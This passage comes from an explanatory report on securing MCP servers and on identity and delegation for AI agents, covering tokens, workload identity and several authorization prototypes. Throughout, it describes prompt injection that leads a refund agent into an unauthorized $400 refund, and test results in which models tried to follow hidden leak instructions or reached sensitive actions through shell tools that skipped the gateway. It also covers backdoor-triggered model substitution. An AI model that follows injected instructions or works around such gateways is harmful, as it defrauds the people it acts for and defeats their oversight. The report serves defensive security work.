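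The MCP server used its own authority, required no login, and had no limit on its rights. But it was only one step in the breach, and the public account doesn't show how much it contributed. A login there might have stopped the attacker, or the attacker might have moved to another poorly protected service. Changing the Grafana password might have prevented the whole breach. Most case reports describe one path that worked and can't show what would have happened with a different control. Chainstack and Mittwald also chose what to publish about their own failures.

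### Flaws in shared libraries

Some gaps come from code that thousands of developers reuse. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript library published five security advisories. One of them, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), concerned servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service. The specification forbids this through audience binding, but a developer could break the rule just by using the official library. Another flaw sent one client's replies to a different client.

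The maintainers released fixed versions, but for three of the five flaws, developers must also change a setting to enable the audience check. Some servers will probably remain exposed because their developers installed the update and assumed it was enough.

The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a client-side flaw in the official Python library could let a malicious server redirect the OAuth exchange, and that versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. A survey that only records whether a server uses OAuth would miss this flaw and count the affected servers as protected.

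Separate teams can also make the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays a researcher's account of one flaw in servers run by Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets a caller choose an address that the server then contacts from inside its own network. The server becomes a confused deputy because it can reach internal systems that the caller can't. The researcher says all five organisations have fixed the flaw, but someone could have exploited it before then. Padilla's software flagged the same weakness on 29 of the 414 servers it tested.

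### Evidence that attackers look for these servers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It added an MCP flaw for the first time on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog* (2026). The flaw was in LiteLLM, a gateway that companies place between their programs and AI services. The authentication check on its MCP connection "failed open", letting through some requests it should have refused. The listing confirms that someone exploited the flaw, but does not show how many organisations were affected.

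Wiz set up honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft, command execution, prompt injection and cryptomining (using someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency) among the recorded activity. Attackers were therefore looking for exposed MCP servers by September 2026. However, honeypots have no real customers, so they can't show how often attacks on working businesses succeed.

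## Proposed standards for agent credentials and delegated authority

A login requirement would have closed many of the open servers found in the internet scans, but a valid token from Maya's login doesn't show which of her agents is acting. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

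### Acting as Maya, as itself or on her behalf

An agent that uses Maya's credential impersonates her. This is the easiest arrangement to build because the payments server needs no changes. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, South (2025) warns that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own.

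The agent can instead have its own account. Maya's employer could then set limits for the agent and switch it off without locking Maya out. This suits overnight jobs that no particular person requested. But if the agent works for the whole shop, the payments server can't apply Maya's $50 limit or refuse Tom's requests, because it receives only the agent's name.

With delegation, the credential names both Maya and the agent. The server can apply the limits of each, and the log records who gave the authority and who used it. South recommends replacing impersonation with this approach, often called "on behalf of".

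### A delegation token for one refund

Many proposals build on the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements called claims. A simplified delegation token for Maya's refund might contain these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-58" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "scope": "payments:read refunds:write",
  "limit": { "order": "1182", "max_usd": 40, "max_refunds": 1 },
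  "exp": 1796465400
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the person whose authority the agent uses. The actor, `act`, is the agent. The audience, `aud`, is the only server that may accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 10:10 UTC on 5 December 2026. These claims are all standard except `limit`, which is made up for this example. The IETF's 2023 standard for rich authorization requests defines a more formal way to express such details.

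When the refund request arrives, the payments server would:

1. Check the signature with the public key of `login.example`, which it already trusts.
2. Check that `aud` is its own address and that the token has not expired.
3. Check that the scope covers refunds and that the order and amount are within the limit.
4. Apply its own rules, such as whether Maya may still give refunds and whether her employer allows this agent to act for her.
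5. Make the refund, count it against the limit, and record both Maya and the agent.

Without a cap on the number of refunds, the agent could keep refunding $40 until 10:10. South suggests capping the number of operations because an agent can do a lot even before a short-lived token expires.

This format works less well when an agent serves several people. Suppose the shop puts one agent in a group chat where both Maya and Tom give it instructions. According to South's white paper, no popular protocol supports such shared agents. The token can name only one subject, so the host would have to work out whose message prompted each call and choose that person's token.

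### Passing the task to a second agent

Suppose the refund agent asks a records agent to check what the customer paid. The records agent needs to read one payment but should not be able to refund it. If the refund agent shared its token, the records agent could do both, and the payments server would attribute the records agent's calls to the refund agent.

OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard since January 2020, offers an alternative. The refund agent sends its token to the authorization server, together with a credential for the records agent and a request for less access. If the authorization server agrees, it issues a new token:

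```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent-12",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-58" }
  },
  "aud": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "scope": "payments:read",
  "limit": { "order": "1182" },
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent now making the call, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed on the task. Maya is still the subject. The new token no longer includes the refund permission and expires five minutes earlier. For Otsuka and colleagues, the defining rule of delegation is that each step may reduce the permitted actions but never add to them.

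The standard defines how to write the chain but not what a server must do with it. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) points out that this leaves enforcement to developers, and that a server has to read through the nested claims to find the chain. A payments server that read only `sub` would still treat the records agent as Maya. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that OAuth's designers never meant it to efficiently handle delegation between agents.

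Token exchange also requires a call to the authorization server at every step, which keeps policy in one place but adds delay. Two other token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting the issuer. The refund agent would add a restriction, such as "read only", and seal it cryptographically so that the records agent could not remove it. But the issuer may have no record of these narrower tokens, which makes them harder to cancel.

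*AIP* (2026), a paper on delegation across MCP and A2A, combines the two approaches, using an ordinary signed JWT for a single step and a Biscuit for longer chains. Its survey of earlier work found no implemented protocol that combined offline narrowing with detailed policies, records of completed work and support for MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. *HDP* (2026) focuses on keeping the chain visible. Each agent adds a signed entry to a record that begins with the human's authorization, so the last agent can check whether a person approved the task and what limits they set.

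Passing on limits between companies is harder because they may not share an authorization server or even use the same names for permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the second agent translate the first agent's plain-language limits into a formal rule for its own systems. It would then send the rule back for the user or the first agent to approve, and the agents would log it. A shop's agent could then detect that a delivery company's agent had understood "this order" as "this customer". But the delivery company would still have to enforce the rule, and the paper acknowledges that relying on a third party creates a point of failure.

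### Tying a token to a key or a running program

All the tokens described so far could still be bearer tokens. If Maya's delegation token is one, a thief could use it and the log would show Maya and the refund agent. Two common methods make a token sender-constrained instead.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to a key pair that the agent's program creates. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With every web request, the program signs a short proof that includes the web address, the request method, the time and a unique value. The payments server checks the signature and checks that the key matches the hash in the token. A thief who has the token but not the private key can't produce a new proof.

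A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, where MCP puts the tool's arguments. Requests to refund $40 and $400 go to the same web address, so DPoP would not detect a change from one to the other in transit. Detecting that change would require a signature over the call itself, as the NSA recommends.

Mutual TLS works on the connection. In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too, and the token contains a hash of the client's certificate. If the shop uses a gateway that ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, the payments server receives the gateway's certificate, so the gateway has to check the client's certificate against the hash in the token.

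Payments companies already have a model for this in FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for high-risk services such as bank transfers. South's white paper explains that FAPI requires sender-constrained tokens that use either DPoP or mutual TLS.

With either method, the private key has to reach the right program. A workload is a running program, such as a service in a cloud container, and workload identity gives it a credential of its own. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard format for these credentials, and its companion system, SPIRE, issues them. SPIRE checks properties of the process, gives it a short-lived credential, and renews that credential automatically, so developers don't need to put a permanent API key in the program's settings.

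SPIFFE works best inside one organisation. The shop can check which machine runs its refund agent, but the payments company can't check the shop's machines and would have to trust the shop's system. If one process runs all three of Maya's agents, a credential for the process doesn't distinguish between them. Otsuka and colleagues add that SPIFFE authenticates "the container and not the content", meaning that it shows that a trusted process sent the request but not what that process will do next.

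### Stolen tokens and manipulated agents

A key or workload credential wouldn't stop the refund agent from obeying the customer's note on order 1182 and paying $400. The agent would sign with the right key and run in the right container, so its request would pass both DPoP and SPIFFE checks. In its comparison of credentials, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proof that an agent holds a key from proof that someone authorized the task.

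| Mechanism | What it proves about the refund | Does it stop a thief who has only the token? | Does it stop a manipulated agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect, a login layer on top of OAuth | Maya logged in | No | No |
| Delegation token | An issuer authorized this agent to act for Maya within stated limits | No | Only if it exceeds the limits |
| DPoP or mutual TLS | The sender holds the key tied to the token | Yes | No |
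| SPIFFE | The shop's system recognised this process | Only if the token is tied to the process's key | No |

None of these is enough alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining them and keeping a record of the chain. It describes one problem as open, which is how to enforce the combination fast enough for agents that change their plans as they work.

The limit is the part of Maya's token that would stop the $400 refund, so it matters who sets it. If the host let the model set the limit after reading the order notes, the customer's text could raise it as easily as it raised the refund.

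### Who sets and signs the limits

South and colleagues want the user to sign them. They propose three linked tokens, built on OAuth and OpenID Connect:

- A **user ID token**, the ordinary proof that Maya logged in.
- An **agent ID token**, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A **delegation token**, which Maya signs. It refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, and contains the limits and an expiry time.

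Maya's signature makes it harder for anyone to claim later that she had not agreed. But she would need a signing key, which software on her phone or computer would probably manage. If that software signed whatever the assistant sent it, the signature would add little evidence that she had agreed.

The researchers also discuss how to turn a request like "refund the lamp" into limits that a server can enforce. They prefer limits on resources, such as one order or one folder, to limits on tasks, because ordinary software can check a list of resources but can't reliably judge whether an action is part of a task. In their design, a model translates the user's words into a formal rule, which the user reviews before it takes effect. They acknowledge that users may miss mistakes and that malicious text could influence the translation. A short confirmation such as "Order 1182, up to $40, once" would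 be easy to check, but a policy covering hundreds of folders would not be.

The researchers acknowledge two other drawbacks of their design. Users may have to approve each agent separately at every service, and the company that provides the login can track which services an agent uses.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases. South's white paper describes two signed documents, called mandates. One records the user's general instruction, and the other approval of a specific purchase. If the user has authorized a purchase in advance, the agent can create the second mandate itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first. A merchant can therefore check the user's instruction, which an ordinary OAuth scope doesn't allow.

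*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard claims for an agent's identity, its delegation chain and evidence about its software. If all agents used the same names for these claims, a payments server wouldn't need separate code for each company's agents.

### What counts as the same agent

All of these tokens have to name the agent, which requires a rule for when two running programs count as the same agent. The Agentic JWT proposal identifies an agent by its configuration, while the Agent Identity Protocol uses a registered key.

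In Agentic JWT, an agent's identity is a hash of its prompt, tools and settings. The shop would register this hash with its authorization server. When the refund agent needed to call the payments server, a small library inside the application would recalculate the hash. If the hash matched and the refund was an approved step in a registered workflow, the authorization server would issue an "intent token". The token identifies the workflow, the current step and the chain of agents that led to it. Each agent also has its own signing key, so another agent in the same application can't reuse its token.

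This would distinguish Maya's agents even when they run in one process, and it would reveal an unapproved change to the refund agent's prompt. But identical copies of the refund agent have the same hash, so the hash alone could not show which copy was issuing refunds in a loop.

Registration is also a burden. As with pinning, even a trivial edit to the description of `create_refund` would create more work, because the hash includes each tool's description and the shop would have to register the agent again. The shop would also have to register each new workflow, which limits an agent's freedom to work out its own steps. Prompts are another problem because they usually contain blanks that the application fills in during a task, for example with the customer's note. Goswami admits that legitimate values are hard to distinguish from injected instructions, and that the system's method for doing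 so still needs testing in a range of real situations.

The evidence for Agentic JWT is thin so far. Goswami built a system of four agents that finds and fixes vulnerable software, and reports that Agentic JWT blocked all the threat requests and added less than two milliseconds of delay. Goswami leaves the full results for a later publication, so readers can't see how many requests the test included or how varied they were.

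*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) takes the other approach. (It is a separate proposal from the delegation paper above, though both use the abbreviation AIP.) The shop records the refund agent's public key in a registry, along with the person or organisation accountable for the agent. For every tool call, the agent then signs a token containing its identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, the time and a nonce.

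A proxy between the agent and its tools makes five checks:

1. The call includes a token.
2. The registry lists the agent as active.
3. The signature matches the registered key.
4. The nonce is new.
5. The token is no more than five minutes old, and its time is no more than 30 seconds ahead of the proxy's clock.

If the call passes, the proxy applies the shop's policy, which can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to approve.

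The draft has gaps that a later version could fix. The hash of the arguments should reveal a change from $40 to $400, but none of the five checks compares the hash with the arguments in the request. The token also names the tool but not its server, so a signature on a call to `create_refund` doesn't show whether the agent meant the payments company or the delivery company. And the token has no field for the user or for earlier agents. The agent sends its OAuth token separately, and nothing in the AIP token links the two. The protocol therefore identifies the agent more clearly than it shows whose authority the agent is using.

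A registered key also stays the same when the agent changes. If the shop replaced the refund agent's model, prompt and tools but kept the key, the registry would still identify it as the same agent. This is convenient for routine updates, but it misses changes that Agentic JWT's hash would detect, including at least the new prompt and tools. An employer who approved an agent after testing it would probably want the hash, while one who mainly wanted a name for the log could manage with the key.

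### Identifiers without a central registrar

Both proposals depend on someone to run the registry. Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which the Agent Network Protocol already uses, remove that dependence.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for decentralized identifiers (DIDs). Companies may copy agents and shut them down within seconds, and those agents may deal with platforms that don't trust each other and have no registrar in common. Suppose a shop's agent has to arrange a return with a small carrier abroad. The two companies share no login provider, and it makes no sense to set one up for a single parcel. With DIDs, each agent could prove control of its identifier straight away.

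A DID can also carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from an issuer about the holder. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a temporary agent that receives a credential for one job on one MCP tool. Someone who stole that credential could do much less with it than with a general API key.

A serious objection to DIDs is the difficulty of recovering from a lost key. Whoever controls the private key controls the DID, so if the shop loses the key, no company can reset it. Backup keys help, but someone has to protect those too. A central registry doesn't automatically solve this. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the owner needs the current key to replace it. A thief could therefore replace a stolen key, and a shop that lost its key would have to register the agent again under a new identifier.

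DIDs can also weaken privacy. If the refund agent used one DID everywhere, the companies it dealt with could compare their records and build a profile of the shop. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a signature scheme that reveals only the necessary parts of a credential and makes separate uses hard to link. But Maya's employer may need those links to investigate a disputed refund, and South's white paper treats this conflict between privacy and accountability as unresolved. Central registries raise similar privacy problems. In the Agent Identity Protocol, anyone who can query the registry can see an agent's record, including who is accountable for it.

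If someone copies an agent along with its private key, both copies can prove control of the same decentralized identifier (DID). Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent is running without tying it to hardware. DIDs are also easy to create, so one person can present a thousand agents as independent parties.

The carrier therefore needs an issuer to vouch for the shop's agent, which brings back the problem of central trust. Ramil and colleagues criticise the zero-trust framework because an attacker who took over an issuer could get it to vouch for a substituted model. They propose comparing an agent's behaviour with a registered baseline, which would not depend on the issuer. They prove that this detects a substitution if the new model's behaviour differs enough on something the system measures. They acknowledge that a model that behaved normally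 on every measure would escape detection. For example, a refund agent could secretly copy customer records while remaining as fast and accurate as before.

Registration of agent identities can far outpace their use, as one blockchain registry shows. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 agent identities registered under a standard called EIP-8004 in August 2026. One network, BNB Smart Chain, had 61.61% of the identities but only 2.22% of the feedback records, which other parties can leave about an agent. The agents on that network may still have been active, since 91% of a sample of wallets linked to MCP services there had sent at least one transaction. However, only 1.48% of the network's identities offered such a service, so the sample is weak evidence about the rest.

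### Which proposals are standards

Developers can already use token exchange, DPoP and mutual TLS, which are published IETF standards. Most agent-specific work is at a much earlier stage. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the IETF, and each version lasts at most six months. An individual draft is one that no working group has adopted, so its publication doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
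|---|---|
| South and colleagues' three tokens | Research paper |
| South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation | Guidance, without a new specification |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Proposal by one author, despite the "1.0" in its name |
| Agentic JWT | Individual internet draft, current version expires on 29 December 2026 |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Individual internet draft, March version expired on 17 September 2026 |

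The Agent Identity Protocol draft is marked as intended for the standards track, but the IETF's record shows no intended status and no group responsible for it. The draft also marks the format of the field for the accountable person as needing more work. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), the newer text for Agentic JWT, aims only for informational status, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. Its scope excludes the safety and unpredictability of the model. Goswami has also applied for a US patent on the design, so companies may want to check the licensing terms before they adopt it.

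Several other drafts also propose standards for agent credentials, including *AgentID Protocol* (Uzua, 2026) and *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), both published in March 2026. Another draft would extend SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove staff accounts, to cover agents. Maya's employer could then remove an agent from all its systems the same way it removes a departing employee.

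The IETF draft known as AIMS combines existing standards into one architecture and includes credentials that carry two identities. It is an individual submission to WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity. Its security sections were still marked "TODO" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026.

NIST's work is also at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no instructions for developers, according to the same review. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

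South's white paper warns that without a common standard, vendors may each build their own identity system for agents. The payments company would then have to support several kinds of agent credential, and a mistake in its code for any one of them could let through an unauthorized refund.

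## Prototypes that check identity at each tool call

Many proposed agent credentials exist only as written designs, which can't show whether a check works or how much it slows an agent down. A prototype shows that a design runs and lets its developers measure the delay, but only for the tasks they chose and the attackers they considered. A perfect score in such a test often means only that the software works as designed.

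Four prototypes from December 2025 to July 2026 differ in what they tie a tool call to. aiAuthZ ties it to a message from a verified user, A2Auth to the set of tools someone approved for the agent, and Binding Agent ID to a registered person and program. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit ties it to the agent's own key and an organisation's rules.

### How a gateway decides

Binding Agent ID gives its proof directly to the other party. The other three can place a gateway between the agent and its tools. For Maya's refund, a gateway would typically:

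1. Receive the call before the payments server does.
2. Work out who is calling from a key, a token or a signed message.
3. Compare the tool's name and arguments with the rules for that caller.
4. Allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to approve.
5. Record the decision and pass on an allowed call.

An ordinary program decides whether to allow each tool call, so persuasive text can't change the decision. Kodathala (2026) tested this in *aiAuthZ* by hiding an instruction to leak data inside logs of increasing length. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, refused the instruction in the shortest log but tried to follow it in all the longer ones. Five models made a total of 12 attempts to follow the instruction, and the gateway blocked them all.

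If the gateway runs inside the agent's process, someone who takes over that process may be able to switch the gateway off or rewrite its rules. aiAuthZ therefore runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for that machine.

### aiAuthZ: from a signed message to a credential

In aiAuthZ, the authority for a call comes from the latest message that a verified user sent. Suppose Maya types "Refund $40 on order 1182". Her software signs the message with a secret key that she shares with the gateway:

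```text
tag = HMAC(Maya's key, [user ID, session ID, SHA256(message), nonce, time])
```

The gateway recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the tag differs, its timestamp is outside a five-minute window, or the nonce has appeared before. Otherwise, it marks the message as the active one in Maya's session for a limited time. The session is the gateway's own record of a conversation, so it doesn't depend on the sessions that MCP dropped in July 2026.

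The agent then calls `create_refund`. Its runtime, the program that runs the agent and sends its calls, must include the session's identifier and the active message's identifier. The gateway looks up who sent the message and applies three sets of rules:

- **Role:** whether someone with Maya's role may use this tool. By default, the gateway refuses any tool that the rules don't list.
- **Arguments:** which file paths, web addresses and recipients the call may name, and how much data it may write.
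- **Rate:** how often the shop's agents may call the tool.

These argument rules don't cap an amount of money, so to enforce Maya's $50 limit, the shop would have to add one that does or leave the check to the payments server.

By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict. It can also forward approved calls, in which case the agent doesn't need to hold the payments key. The agent uses a placeholder name for the key, and the gateway inserts the real key only after approving the call.

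A serious weakness of gateways is that an agent may have another route to the same action, and keeping the key away from the agent also helps with this. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools on in tests with two runtimes, the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that checks a runtime's settings for tools that offer such a route, and a network setup that makes the gateway the agent's only outside connection. These measures help only if the shop uses them.

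Maya's signing key must also stay off the agent's machine, where an intruder could use it to sign messages in her name. The gateway shares the key, so its records, like AttestMCP's, can't prove to an outsider that Maya sent a message.

### If the agent cites the wrong message

The gateway refuses a call that cites one of Maya's earlier messages, because only her latest message is active. It also refuses a call from Tom's session that cites Maya's message.

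A runtime that serves both Maya and Tom could get around the second check. It holds both users' sessions and message identifiers, and its credential identifies the runtime, not the user. If a fault or an intruder attached Maya's session and message to a call that Tom had prompted, the two identifiers would match and the gateway would apply Maya's permissions. Giving each user a separate runtime, with a credential that works only for that user's sessions, would prevent this.

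Timing can also cause errors. Suppose Maya asks for the refund, then asks about her shifts while the agent is still working. The second message becomes the active one. If the runtime cites the first message, the gateway rejects a legitimate refund. If it cites the second, the refund goes through, but the record links it to a question about shifts.

In the most important case, every identifier is correct. Maya asks the agent to look up order 1182, and the agent follows an instruction in the customer's note to request a refund, correctly citing Maya's message. The gateway doesn't check whether that message asked for a refund. Kodathala acknowledges that when an injected instruction runs under the active user's own authority, only that user's argument and rate rules limit it. Per-message identity stops Tom from using Maya's authority, but it doesn't stop an agent working for Maya from following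 instructions in a note.

### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on a study in which 20 researchers probed live agents for two weeks. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it made the dangerous call even once. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused in only half the scenarios.

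No dangerous call got through the gateway. Kodathala concedes that this result was almost guaranteed, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners.

A second test better isolates the value of identity. It compared three sets of rules on nine scenarios:

| Rules in force | Scenarios blocked |
|---|---|
| Per-message identity and argument rules | 9 of 9 |
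| Argument rules only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five scenarios that argument rules missed, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. A gateway that doesn't check the caller's identity has to allow such a tool for everyone or for no one. The other two rows show results for simplified versions that Kodathala built based on published systems. The zero for delegation tokens is also weak evidence against them, since their designers expect services to combine the tokens with a policy.

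The gateway was less useful on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Even without a defence, no attack achieved its goal against either of the two models tested there, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models did make seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them all, but it did so with a list of known payees rather than the identity check. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

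Kodathala reports a delay of 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision. That figure excludes the network trip to the gateway's separate machine, which would probably take much longer than the decision. It also looks too low for what the paper describes as a policy check plus two encrypted database writes.

### A2Auth: a certificate for a set of tools

aiAuthZ checks who sent the request but not whether the agent has changed since the shop approved it. That is the main concern of Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a separate work from the server scan by Zhou and colleagues. Its prototype, A2Auth, gives each agent a certificate that names its model and contains a hash of its complete set of tools:

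```text
approved = SHA256(each tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions)
current  = SHA256(the same details for the tools the agent has now)
Allow access only if current = approved
```

Suppose the shop certifies its refund agent with two tools, `read_payment` and `create_refund`, and someone later adds `send_email`. The hash no longer matches, so the agent loses access to the payments server, even though the two payment tools are unchanged. It regains access only when a person or organisation with authority over the agent approves a new certificate. An ordinary OAuth token would have kept working. New conversations and memories don't affect the hash.

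Pinning would block only a tool whose definition had changed. A2Auth's stricter response makes sense because tools can be more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read payments and send email can leak customer data, which neither tool could do alone.

The check needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. A gateway can refuse a call to a tool that the certificate doesn't cover, but it can't detect a tool that a compromised agent reaches by another route. For closed-source tools, the code hash covers only the public description, so a provider can change the code unnoticed.

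Certificates also need upkeep. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to compute, but human review would take far longer. Letting a certificate accept a range of versions saves work, but it also lets some changes through without a new review.

### Rerunning the model

A valid certificate doesn't prove that the agent used the model it names. A2Auth checks this afterwards by running the declared model again on the recorded input, with the same settings, and comparing the outputs. Its simplest measure is:

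```text
similarity = characters that match in the same position / length of longer output
```

The method works only if a model gives nearly the same answer when rerun, and models vary widely in how consistently they do so. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers at the setting that minimises randomness. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 for similarity to its own earlier outputs, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Outputs from different models scored 0.114 on average. A rerun of Kimi K2.5 therefore differs from its original output almost as much as another model's output would.

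One comparison is weak evidence for this reason. Even at the best threshold for this measure, the rates of the two possible errors, rejecting the right model and accepting a wrong one, add up to about 43%. More comparisons help. If a substitute model passes *n* independent checks, then with 99% confidence the share of similar requests on which it would fail is at most:

`1 − 0.01^(1/n)`

The bound is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200, assuming the checks resemble real use. An attacker could make a model misbehave only on refunds above $1,000, and all of those refunds could fall within the remaining 2.3%.

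Zhou also fine-tuned three small open models to contain hidden triggers. The rerun check detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the fine-tuning also changed their ordinary answers. But this rate doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag an unaltered model, and Zhou leaves open whether it would catch stealthier substitutions. The shop would also need continued access to the exact version of the model, which its provider might retire.

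A successful rerun shows that the declared model probably produced the output. If the customer's note led the model to choose a $400 refund, a rerun with the same note should produce the same choice, so the check would pass.

### A2Auth's results

Zhou tested the whole system on a five-agent research assistant, using real calls to Claude. A2Auth detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a swapped model and an altered record. Certificate checks caught five, the log caught one and a rerun caught the other. The rerun came after the agents had finished, so in the shop's case it might expose a bad refund but could not prevent it.

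Standard OAuth and an ordinary logging system caught none of the seven attacks. This comparison favours A2Auth, since each attack broke a rule that only A2Auth is designed to enforce. The rerun test used a similarity threshold of 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4's outputs averaged only 0.823 when compared with each other, so the test would probably reject some honest outputs.

There were no false alarms in 90 clean runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, and writing the log took 91% of the added time. Zhou puts the total added time for a single MCP call at about 0.62 milliseconds. A more private version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without showing all of it, and verifying the proof takes about 14 milliseconds.

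### Binding Agent ID: a person, a program and a proof

Even with certificates, someone who steals the refund agent's key could run a different program and sign its calls as the refund agent. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the program part of the agent's identity. Its system, BAID, has three parts.

The first ties the agent to its operator. A camera captures Maya's face, and a neural network turns the image into a list of 128 numbers. The software compares this list with one stored when she set up the agent, and the agent runs only if the two are similar enough.

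The second part publishes the link on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Maya first proves to an approved institution that she is a real, legally identifiable person. She then registers an agent identifier built from her own identifier, a name, a hash of the agent's settings and a commitment to its program. The commitment works like a hash of the code. Other companies can look up the agent and find the user behind it without learning her real name.

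The Ethereum blockchain charges for each change to the ledger in "gas", a unit of computing work. Registering a user took about 390,000 units, registering an agent about 508,000, and an update about 129,000. The price of a unit varies, so the cost in money does too.

The third part is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. BAID runs the agent's program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that this exact program turned specific inputs into a specific output. A changed program has a different commitment, so it can't produce a valid proof for the registered agent, even with the stolen key. Each proof also verifies the previous one, which stops anyone from skipping or reordering steps.

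Lin and colleagues measured the proofs on a laptop-class Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Time to create proof | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Check of the agent's settings | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn of the task | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The five proofs together took more than two and a half minutes to create, while the program itself ran in well under a second. Verification is fast enough for a payments server to do it on every call. The paper's appendix describes the final proof as having a constant size of 150 to 250 KB, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 KB at each step. At that rate, a 100-turn conversation would end with a proof of around 25 MB.

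### Why proof of the code is not proof of a sound decision

In BAID, the agent's program sends its prompt to a remote service such as OpenAI's, and a related technique called zkTLS proves that the reply came from that service unaltered. BAID doesn't prove what happened inside the language model. Zhou's description of BAID as proving the model's entire computation in about 120 seconds doesn't match the BAID paper's account or its measurements.

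Suppose the program sends Maya's request and the customer's note to the model, the model replies with a $400 refund, and the program makes the call. The proof is valid because the registered program ran, the reply was genuine, and the program handled it as its code required. The proof would still be valid if the code had a bug that doubled every refund, because the commitment identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct.

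The face check has a similar limit. Lin and colleagues present it as a defence against hijacked commands, and it could stop a stranger from starting the agent. But Maya's face would still match while the agent read the customer's note. The proof also shows only that two lists of numbers were similar, not that one came from a camera a moment ago, so an intruder who controlled the machine might be able to submit the stored list as if it came from a new image.

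The program commitment also doesn't cover tools that the agent discovers later. As Zhou points out, an agent can start using a new MCP server without any change to its program, so the commitment would stay the same. A2Auth's certificate is meant to detect such additions.

### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April 2026. It has versions for several programming languages and is closer to a product than the three research prototypes, but Microsoft labelled it a preview. Microsoft says the toolkit works with MCP as a control layer between the MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool definitions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, then checks each call against written rules and inspects the server's reply.

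Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, so the gateway can tell the refund agent from the records agent. Each agent also has a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls when the agent breaks a rule and can recover with good behaviour. The shop could require a high score for `create_refund` and a lower one for looking up an order.

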